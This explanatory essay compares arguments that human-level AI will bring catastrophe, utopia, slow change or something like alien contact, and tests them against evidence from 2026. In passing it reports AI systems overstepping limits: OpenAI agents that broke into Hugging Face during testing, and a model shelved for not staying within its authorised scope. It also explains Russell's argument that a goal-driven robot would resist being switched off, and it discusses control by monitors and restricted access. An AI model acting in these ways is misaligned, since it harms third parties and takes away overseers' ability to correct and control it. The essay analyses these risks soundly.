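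The incident also bears on whether people would correct such AI in time. OpenAI contained the agents and later paused part of its training for two weeks. Someone with Carlsmith's view can cite the response as a case of people noticing a warning and acting on it, while someone with Soares's view can point out that the agents had already broken into another company and that OpenAI resumed the training.

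*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers no theory that data could refute. This criticism is fair if the book's defenders treat an AI's bad behaviour as confirmation and its good behaviour as pretence. But researchers can test parts of the argument on existing systems, including how often training produces the wrong goal and how often more training corrects it. They can't yet test whether the results would hold for an AI capable enough to recognise the test and gain by passing it.

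## The argument that it will go well

Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong and superintelligence would not kill everyone, life might not get much better, so a utopian forecast needs its own argument. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolates from a trend. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman of OpenAI argue that a shortage of intelligence holds back science and medicine. The investor Marc Andreessen points out that past fears of new technologies were mostly wrong. These arguments rest on different evidence, so one can fail without weakening the others.

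### Kurzweil's accelerating progress

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that technology advances exponentially. As a forecast about human welfare, the argument runs:

1. People use each generation of technology to build the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially.
2. When one method reaches its limits, people find another, so the growth continues.
3. Technological progress makes life better, roughly in proportion.
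4. Therefore life will improve far more in this century than it did in the last.

For computing, the first two premises have good support. Kurzweil compared the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote in 2001. He expected engineers to run out of room to shrink transistors by 2019, but he expected computing to keep improving by other means, as it has. He also expected the doublings to come ever faster, but the growth factor of 1.5 a year that Genewein and colleagues use means a doubling about every 20 months, which is slower than the yearly doubling he reported.

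Progress in general has no unit like calculations per second. Kurzweil says that its rate doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. This figure follows from the assumed doubling, since ten decades, each at twice the rate of the one before, add up to 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* found the claim roughly plausible at first, but concluded after a little arithmetic that it must be wildly wrong.

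Kurzweil's forecast can now be checked against the first 25 years of this century. By his reckoning, they would contain 100 years of progress at the rate of 2000, four times as much as the whole twentieth century. World life expectancy rose from about 32 years to about 66 during the twentieth century, and it has risen by about seven years since. Life expectancy responds slowly to new inventions, but a speed-up that large should be visible somewhere outside computing.

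The third premise also attributes all past gains to technology. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, yet smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. It disappeared only after the World Health Organization ran a worldwide campaign to find cases and vaccinate the people around them. The vaccine was necessary, but without the campaign many people would have gone on dying of a preventable disease. Extending the trend in human welfare therefore means assuming that institutions will keep contributing to it, even if human-level AI changes them too.

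Kurzweil presents the Singularity as inevitable, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a university publication that shares its title with an essay by Amodei. He writes that progress will "literally get out of our control", but that superhuman intelligences will use a trivial part of their power to look after people who choose to stay unenhanced. This outcome would be catastrophic if people lost control for good. Kurzweil could reply that people will merge with the machines, so those in control will still be human. Either way, he is predicting what the most powerful minds will want, which can't be inferred from trends in computing speed.

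### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, gives a more careful argument. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could achieve in its first five to ten years. A good outcome requires four things:

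1. AI of this kind exists.
2. Far more research talent would greatly speed up science and medicine.
3. The resulting discoveries reach the people who need them.
4. People keep control of the AI, and nobody uses it to cause a disaster.

Most of his argument is about the second premise. Extra intelligence helps only where intelligence is scarce, just as extra pilots do little for an air force that is short of planes. Amodei thinks intelligence is scarce in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in the field. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that researchers adapted from the immune system of bacteria.

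Amodei thinks more talent could produce such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. At ten discoveries a year, five to ten years would bring the number that now takes 50 to 100 years. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century". He expects it to include the prevention or cure of nearly all infectious diseases and most cancer, and perhaps a human lifespan of 150 years.

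Amodei also names what would limit the speed-up: the pace of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. The most important question is whether these limits cap the number of discoveries or only delay them. Suppose a drug needs five rounds of experiments, each taking a year and depending on the one before. The drug would take at least five years, however intelligent the researchers were. But a thousand teams working in parallel could finish a thousand drugs in the same five years. This is why he is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one.

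Niko McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, replies that many of the bottlenecks are in the laboratory. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week. Human cells divide only about once a day. Nobody can reliably say without trying it whether a plant gene will make a working protein in a bacterium. One laboratory took six months to discover that an experiment kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. McCarty doesn't deny that AI will speed up biology, but he thinks researchers first need faster experiments and better data, partly to train the AI.

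Amodei would answer that the AI he describes, besides analysing data, designs experiments, directs robots or people to run them, and invents the faster methods that McCarty wants. That is a good answer if enough of the delay comes from poor methods, but it is weaker when the process being studied is itself slow, as ageing is, unless researchers can find early signs that a treatment works. The tenfold figure is also a guess, because Amodei gives reasons to think that talent matters but doesn't measure how much. If the true factor were three, ten years would bring thirty years of progress rather than a hundred, which would still transform medicine.

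### Who would get the cures

Amodei is much less sure of the third premise. He argues that drugs that work well usually do reach patients, and regulators approved messenger RNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. But cures can spread unevenly. At the end of 2021, about three in four people in rich countries had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in the poorest countries. The remaining obstacles were money, factories, transport and political choices rather than science.

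Amodei is less confident that AI can reduce inequality and raise growth than that it can invent things, because economies involve many human constraints. He also sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace". AI could equally help governments with propaganda and surveillance. He hopes a coalition of democracies will gain the lead in AI and share the benefits, but he says success will take great effort and is perhaps not even likely.

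The fourth premise is an assumption. Amodei says he is describing a world in which "everything goes right", and that his predictions could easily be wrong. His essay is therefore a conditional forecast, and even Yudkowsky could accept its medical part. Suppose a pessimist thinks the cures have a 0.8 chance of arriving if people keep control of AI and avoid disaster, but only a 0.1 chance that people will do so. The probability she gives to people managing this and the cures arriving is then 0.08. Quoting the essay as a prediction that AI will cure most diseases leaves out the condition, and she and an optimist disagree about how likely that condition is to be met.

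Amodei followed it with an essay on the dangers in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he expected AI as capable as all humans within two years, and the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In September he called for the industry to slow down, which suggests he was not sure the outcome would be good.

Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), sounds more certain. He writes that the "takeoff has started" and that the 2030s will bring abundant intelligence and energy, which he considers the main limits on human progress so far. But he too attaches conditions: "with abundant intelligence and energy (and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else." Good governance can be hard to achieve. Venezuela has some of the world's largest oil reserves, but its economy still shrank by roughly three quarters in the years after 2013.

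Altman's plan is to solve the alignment problem, which means making AI reliably act on what people want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He offers both steps as what people should do, not as forecasts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. Altman's tone does suggest a prediction, but his reasoning supports only a hope that depends on the alignment problem being solvable in time.

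### What AI contributed to science in 2026

Altman expected systems capable of "novel insights" to arrive in 2026, and in mathematics they probably have. On 6 October, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, so others can verify the logic without relying on OpenAI. People still have to check that each formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and judge whether the result matters. Manuscripts without a Lean proof need ordinary expert review, and OpenAI says they could contain errors.

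Credit for a discovery is harder to check than a proof. In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in the New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude may still have contributed something valuable, but we can learn little from the case about how fast AI could make such discoveries without years of human work to build on.

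In July, Kirgis and colleagues described a more independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents two unpublished research questions on which other scientists had already written papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a general conclusion, and newer models may do better.

This evidence supports Amodei's second premise most strongly in fields where his limiting factors are weakest, such as mathematics. Mathematicians don't need cell cultures or patients, and a computer can check a proof almost immediately. Even if AI sped up mathematics a hundredfold, biology might speed up only a little. To test his estimate, researchers would have to count the new methods that work in other laboratories and the new treatments that work in clinical trials, then compare the rate with earlier decades.

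### Were past fears wrong?

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argues that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic but did far more good than harm. He considers AI another technology that people own and control, so he concludes that the current fears are probably exaggerated too and that people should expect great benefits.

He concedes that many technologies have had bad outcomes, and that a panic doesn't mean there is nothing to worry about. This leaves him with the modest conclusion that loud alarm is poor evidence of danger. It doesn't follow that AI is safe, still less that it will save the world. He is also more confident that AI won't destroy the world than that it will save it, writing near the start of the essay that it "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it".

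Andreessen cites the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old, failed warnings about new technology. We can't use such a collection to work out what share of warnings fail. In notes on the essay, the writer Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, for example, correctly warned in 1925 that adding lead to petrol would slowly poison people in cities. Drivers in Algeria could still buy leaded petrol until 2021.

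The record of extinction predictions has a deeper bias, because only survivors can examine it. If civilizations on a thousand planets each invented ten technologies, and each technology had a 10% chance of killing everyone on its planet, about 350 civilizations would survive. Their historians would find that every past prediction of extinction had been wrong, yet the eleventh technology would be as dangerous as the others. They would find the same record if the risk from each technology had been one in a million. This bias doesn't affect smaller disasters, which leave people alive to record them. The history of accidents and near misses is therefore better evidence than humanity's survival so far.

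Andreessen's comparison also depends on AI staying under human control as earlier technologies have, which the pessimists doubt. He argues that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. But Deep Blue and the agents that broke into Hugging Face pursued results without being alive.

Besides history, he cites research finding that more intelligent people tend to have better health, higher incomes and more success in resolving conflicts. He expects AI that adds to everyone's intelligence to improve all of these. Some of these advantages, such as knowing how to avoid an illness, would remain if everyone had them, but others depend on being more intelligent than someone else. If both sides in a lawsuit have equally clever lawyers, for example, one side still loses. Better advice for both sides in a war may only make them better at killing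 each other.

### The same power can do harm

The physicist Michael Nielsen makes this a general objection in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). He argues that a deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it. He takes the point partly from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". For example, a biologist who understands how viruses evade the immune system can design better vaccines or a deadlier virus.

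Nielsen's main worry is what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a simple and cheap method that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but before physicists understood nuclear fission, nobody would have believed that bringing two lumps of metal together could destroy a city. Nielsen thinks people will probably find such recipes eventually if science continues under existing institutions, and that superintelligence would speed up the search. He admits that he relies partly on intuition, and that people with different training often have the opposite intuition.

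If he is right, solving the alignment problem is not enough, because a perfectly obedient AI would also obey a doomsday cult. Suppose one adult in ten million would kill everyone if she could. If only 10,000 specialists have the necessary skill, and they are as likely as anyone else to have the wish, the expected number with both is 0.001. If AI gives the skill to five billion people, the expected number is 500. Developers could train the AI to refuse such requests, but then the outcome depends on every sufficiently capable AI refusing them.

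Optimists answer that defences improve too. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people should speed up technologies that favour defence, such as protection against pandemics and more secure software. Amodei forecasts an AI that could prevent nearly all natural infectious diseases, and such an AI would probably help against artificial ones as well. Nielsen accepts that whether a recipe is ruinous depends on what people have already built. For example, a virus is far less dangerous to a population that is already immune.

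Speed can decide whether a defence works. A new disease whose infections double every three days could go from one person to a million in 60 days and to everyone on Earth in about 100 if nothing slows it. A vaccine that takes nine months would come too late. Amodei thinks regulators could arguably have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months. Approving a vaccine for the new disease that fast would leave time to protect most people before they were infected, provided that factories could make billions of doses almost at once. Defenders would do better if they had stockpiles, clean indoor air and early warning systems in place before anyone released the disease.

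A utopian outcome also has to last. If the defences have a 1% chance of failing each year, they have about a 37% chance of holding for a century. If AI helps to cut the annual risk to 0.01%, that chance rises to 99%. Research that cures diseases does not automatically lower the annual risk, and some of it may raise it, so whether the outcome lasts depends heavily on whether people fund the defences before they need them.

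## The argument that little will change

People who expect human-level AI to change little may mean that it would want nothing for itself, and so would never try to take over. Or they may mean that society would absorb it over decades, as it absorbed electricity.

### Intelligence without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal. Humans have intelligence and a desire for power because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped both. Engineers who design a program for a job don't make it compete for status or territory.

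Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Our ancestors lived in groups, where dominance brought food and mates, so evolution favoured those who sought it. LeCun often mentions orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary and, he says, have no wish to dominate anyone.

This is a good argument against the idea that a machine will start to resent its owners or crave power for its own sake. But the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe requires only instrumental convergence, not a craving for power. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even if it has no survival instinct.

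In a public discussion in 2019, LeCun replied to Russell that the robot's reason to avoid being switched off disappears once it has delivered the coffee. He added that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Both points are reassuring about short errands. But companies also want AI for jobs that last for years, such as running a business, and nobody yet knows how to build in such safeguards reliably.

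Pinker's premise that intelligence doesn't produce ambition is less comforting than he suggests, because by the same reasoning it doesn't produce kindness either. An AI's aims will depend on how developers train it. Today's models learn from a vast amount of text written by people with evolved drives, so they could pick up some human ambition without evolving it.

Even if AI has no aims, the people using it will, so the claim that society would absorb it slowly needs a separate argument.

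### From invention to effect

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known version of that argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. They argue that many things have to happen between an increase in AI capability and a change in society, and that each takes time. They don't predict small effects, and in a September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point out that the essay compares AI to electricity in its second sentence.

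Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* explains the four stages of this process. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a World Bank talk named after the essay, gives an example of each, a way to measure it and the things that slow it down:

| Stage | Example | Measure | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into popular ideas |
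| Innovation, or turning methods into products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps | Products work in demonstrations but not reliably |
| Adoption by people and firms | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning to use the product, and safety |
| Diffusion, as society adapts | Highly personalised products | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms, and changing laws and norms |

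The early stages also depend on the later ones, because developers learn how to improve a product by seeing how people use it. Newman contrasts AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars took more than two decades, largely because engineers had to test each improvement on real roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable work to be more like driving than like chess. Much of the knowledge this work requires is secret or unwritten. Laboratory tests can also mislead. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

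They also think people exaggerate how fast AI is spreading. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people still have to change how they work.

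### How factories electrified

Narayanan's historical model for diffusion is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and leather belts carried the power to each machine. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarises the economic historian Paul David's finding that factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else, which made almost no measurable difference to productivity.

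The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then remove the shafts, move into lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Electric motors drove less than 5% of American factory machinery in 1899, and according to *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT*, they reached half only in the 1920s. David attributed much of the delay to old factories that still worked well enough that replacing them didn't pay. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited in an IMF (2025) magazine article, found that steam's productivity gains also came late, only after 1830, more than fifty years after James Watt improved the engine.

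Slow effects can still be large, and the change this argument predicts is small only compared with extinction or the end of ageing. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% but continued for decades. An economy that grows by 3% a year more than quadruples in fifty years, while one that grows by 1% becomes only about two thirds larger. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, just as machines took over most physical work. They expect many people's jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it.

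### Why they expect people to keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is how well a system can solve problems, from power, which is how much it can change the world around it. A very capable AI has little power if nobody gives it access to money, machines or networks. They expect companies to limit this access because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and they want regulators to reinforce this incentive. Companies could give each system only the access its job requires, or have simpler and more trusted AI monitor it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this kind of control is possible without solving the alignment problem and "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

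Events in 2026 provide evidence for and against this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's benefits and risks arise when companies deploy it, not when they develop it. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer was using them for that purpose. In September, however, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this sort of commercial caution, but a company that is cautious about releasing models can still lose control of one during testing.

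They also call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". Part of their forecast therefore depends on people following their advice and continuing to supervise AI even when it would be cheaper not to.

### What had changed by 2026

Software is a good place to look for early effects of AI, because AI is unusually good at writing code and programmers' tools record much of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They had records of when each developer used AI tools, and compared those who started using a tool with similar developers who had not.

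Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with agents that work interactively with the programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own. But MIT Sloan reports that developers using AI started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total app use.

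They attribute the gap to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0 would mean not at all. A standard formula shows what it implies. Suppose AI effort A and human effort H both start at 1 and matter equally:

Output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

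The exponent of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If A rises to 2.8 while H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even an infinite A would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, but similar weights would also limit output to a small gain, because people can't review and test code any faster.

Results from other studies vary more. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a controlled study in which an AI assistant helped people finish a task faster, and a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down on projects they knew well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who submitted about 40% more code changes in the weeks when they used AI most. Some of that difference may arise because engineers both write more code and use more AI in busy weeks. Counting releases also misses software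 that people write only for themselves.

Surveys of companies also suggest gradual change. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) that the share of firms telling the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years for half of firms to use AI. This is faster than electric motors spread, but a firm can use AI without reorganising anything. *AI: A Normal Technology?* describes another survey, which found that 69% of firms were using AI but that executives used it for only about an hour and a half a week.

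McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit was still 37%. These figures are self-reported, and "any effect" could be large or tiny. Still, they fit the history of electrification, in which firms installed electric motors before they redesigned their factories.

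AI companies' revenue has grown far faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in September 2026, and a source told Reuters that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If these figures are right, customers are adopting AI much faster than the Census survey suggests, because the survey counts a firm once however much it spends. But the two companies' combined revenue is still less than half a per cent of American economic output, and revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain from AI.

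Automating AI research could matter more, because it might remove some of the limits on how fast inventions are made. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic produced the ratings with its own models. OpenAI also said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", but Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully.

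So far, this doesn't seem to have made AI improve much faster. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. The best score rose about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, close to the trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Partial automation might have so little effect because the work left to people limits the overall speed. If AI did 26% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90%, it would be 10 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. Human bottlenecks can therefore keep the effects of automation small for a long time, after which the effects can grow quite suddenly.

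### Common ground with AI 2027

In April 2025, the month *AI as Normal Technology* appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build superintelligence. In November, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by members of both teams. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

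They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, which would probably not happen before 2029. Until then, people whose tasks AI took over could probably move to other tasks, and AI would speed up research without transforming it. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

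Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with *AI 2027* about safety more than one might expect. Both held that nobody had solved the alignment problem, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. They disagreed about whether methods of control other than alignment would be enough for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those methods to help manage AI's effects, while *AI 2027* expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

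Some of the shared forecasts now look too cautious. The two groups thought AI might match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3. By September 2026, Astra had come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, though in only one of the test's two set-ups. The groups also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts suggest that this forecast is already wrong for mathematics, unless "independently" means that AI must also choose the problems and check the results.

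In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI would do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, because they thought people were already close to the limit of what is possible. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity costs donors money but may not be against their interests as they see them, so this result doesn't strictly refute the prediction, but it suggests that people were further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

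Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have also revised their forecasts. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. Automated research has grown since then, which fits the early part of their account, but the rapid acceleration they expect to follow has not appeared. In a 2021 essay, Kokotajlo described the next five years of AI with what Narayanan and Kapoor call eerie accuracy, but he later conceded that he had been largely wrong about its effects on society.

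### If AI could replace the workers

Those who expect slow change are confident that people will continue to set the pace. In the formula for software output, human effort (H) limited the gains because it stayed at 1. If AI could also do the reviewing, testing and planning, both inputs could rise tenfold, and output would then rise tenfold too. Demirer and colleagues measured what happens while people do a necessary part of the work, so their result can't show what would happen if people no longer did.

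Past technologies always left people work to do. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that when machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that needed brain power, and asks where they would go if machines replaced that too. *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects at first wouldn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Unlike an electric motor, a human-level AI might be able to redesign the factory around itself.

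If AI could do the whole of a human worker's job, several of the obstacles that slow its adoption would weaken. Companies would not have to wait for their staff to learn new tools, and whatever one copy of the AI learned could be passed to the others. Established firms might still reorganise slowly, but new firms could organise themselves around AI from the start. If these firms started with 0.1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have just over half of it in nine years, even if no established firm changed.

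Other limits would remain, including the slow experiments that hold back medicine. Laws can require a human to approve a decision, and institutions can resist change for a very long time. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are plain. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, even though nobody seems to have identified an ability in which radiologists still beat AI.

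Limits set by law last only as long as people enforce them. Newman suggests that start-ups, or countries with few regulations, could adopt AI quickly and outcompete more careful rivals. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly and that there are strict limits on how fast it can improve.

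Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because AI would have to learn from doing real tasks in real organisations before it could replace workers. It would therefore have to spread through the economy before transforming it, and the speed limits would slow it down long before it could escape them.

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asks Narayanan what would happen if AI got better at transferring what it learns. An AI might master skills for which data is easy to collect, such as programming, and then need very little practice elsewhere. Researchers could test this by measuring how much practice each generation of models needs to become reliable in a new workplace. If the amount falls steeply, the argument for slow change becomes much weaker.

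Narayanan and Kapoor confidently forecast that AI will approach the strongest form of human-level ability slowly, and they accept that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. If strong AGI comes later, they think their view could remain useful until then, but they don't claim to know what the world would be like afterwards. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

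## The comparison with first contact

The comparisons so far have been with things people have studied, such as electricity, evolution and chess. Other writers think nothing on Earth is similar enough to human-level AI, and compare it with the arrival of an unknown intelligence from space. If the comparison is exact, nobody can know the outcome. But the best-known writers who use it draw narrower conclusions.

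### Russell's email, Alexander's starship and Carlsmith's bears

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell imagines an email from a superior alien civilisation. As TIME's *Stuart Russell* recounts, the aliens write, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years", and get the automatic response "Humanity is currently out of office." Russell's point is that people are unprepared. This holds whether or not the aliens are friendly, because even a friendly visit on that scale would take a lot of preparation.

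The automatic response is less fair as a description of humanity's response to AI now than it was in 2019, since METR investigates AI incidents and OpenAI has paused some of its training for safety reasons. The story also leaves out that people are building AI themselves. TIME notes that Russell spent the first half of his career hastening its arrival. People could only prepare for aliens, whereas they can also delay AI, change its design or stop building it.

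In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a reply to Tyler Cowen, the blogger Scott Alexander uses aliens to argue against a different mistake, which is to assume that we are safe because the outcome is uncertain. He imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Its crew might want to share their technology, study us, buy uranium for their reactor, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus. They might have died long ago, or they might kill everyone. Nothing like this has happened before, so there is no base rate, but nobody would conclude that the ship must be harmless.

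Any base rate again depends on the reference class. Alexander gets a risk near 0% from about a hundred major inventions, none of which killed humanity, and a risk near 100% from about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species replaced our less intelligent ancestors. Users of the forum LessWrong call such exchanges "reference class tennis". Both classes are poor matches for AI. None of the inventions could make plans. The early human species didn't design their successors, and some may have disappeared by evolving into the next species.

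The starship is frightening because we can tell from its size that its builders are far more powerful than we are and from its course that it is coming here, but we have no evidence of what they want. Novelty alone doesn't explain the fear. In 1967, astronomers picked up regular radio pulses from space that nobody could explain, later traced to a type of collapsed star, and people didn't fear for their lives. In Alexander's example, we therefore already know a good deal about the starship. The example applies to human-level AI only if such AI would also combine great power with unknown goals.

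Carlsmith asks what attitude people should take towards human-level AI. He opens his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (January 2024) with a two-line argument that such AI would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He admits that the argument is "very far from airtight", partly because "we get to build the aliens". He also regrets presenting a new kind of mind mainly as a threat, when meeting one could also be a time for wonder.

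Carlsmith describes two documentaries. In *My Octopus Teacher*, the filmmaker Craig Foster dives every day off the coast of South Africa until a wild octopus trusts him enough to ride on his hand. In *Grizzly Man*, Timothy Treadwell spends thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, refusing to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003, one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clean up the site said Treadwell had acted as if the bears were people in bear costumes. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, which someone can do while still carrying bear spray.

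Both men were gentle, but their encounters ended differently because a bear, unlike an octopus that size, can kill a man. Treadwell had more than a decade of experience suggesting that the bears wouldn't hurt him, but it covered only the situations he had already survived.

### What researchers expect from aliens

Researchers who study contact with extraterrestrials have an even harder forecasting problem, because they have no examples at all. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, responded by listing as wide a range of possibilities as they could. They counted as contact any way in which extraterrestrials affect humanity, and sorted the scenarios by the result for people:

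| Result for humanity | Example |
|---|---|
| Beneficial | Aliens tell people how to end hunger or avoid a technological disaster |
| Neutral | Aliens watch Earth from the asteroid belt and nobody notices |
| Harmful, intentionally | Aliens destroy humanity because they expect it to spread and threaten other civilisations |
| Harmful, unintentionally | Aliens bring a disease to which no human is immune |

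In some first-contact scenarios, the results don't match the aliens' intentions. If aliens attacked and lost, people could benefit by copying their technology. Aliens who valued every life equally might still destroy humanity if they could support more lives with Earth's resources. Benevolent aliens might also lose control of an AI they had built, which might then destroy civilisations far from its makers. So even someone who knew that an AI meant well could not be sure that people would benefit.

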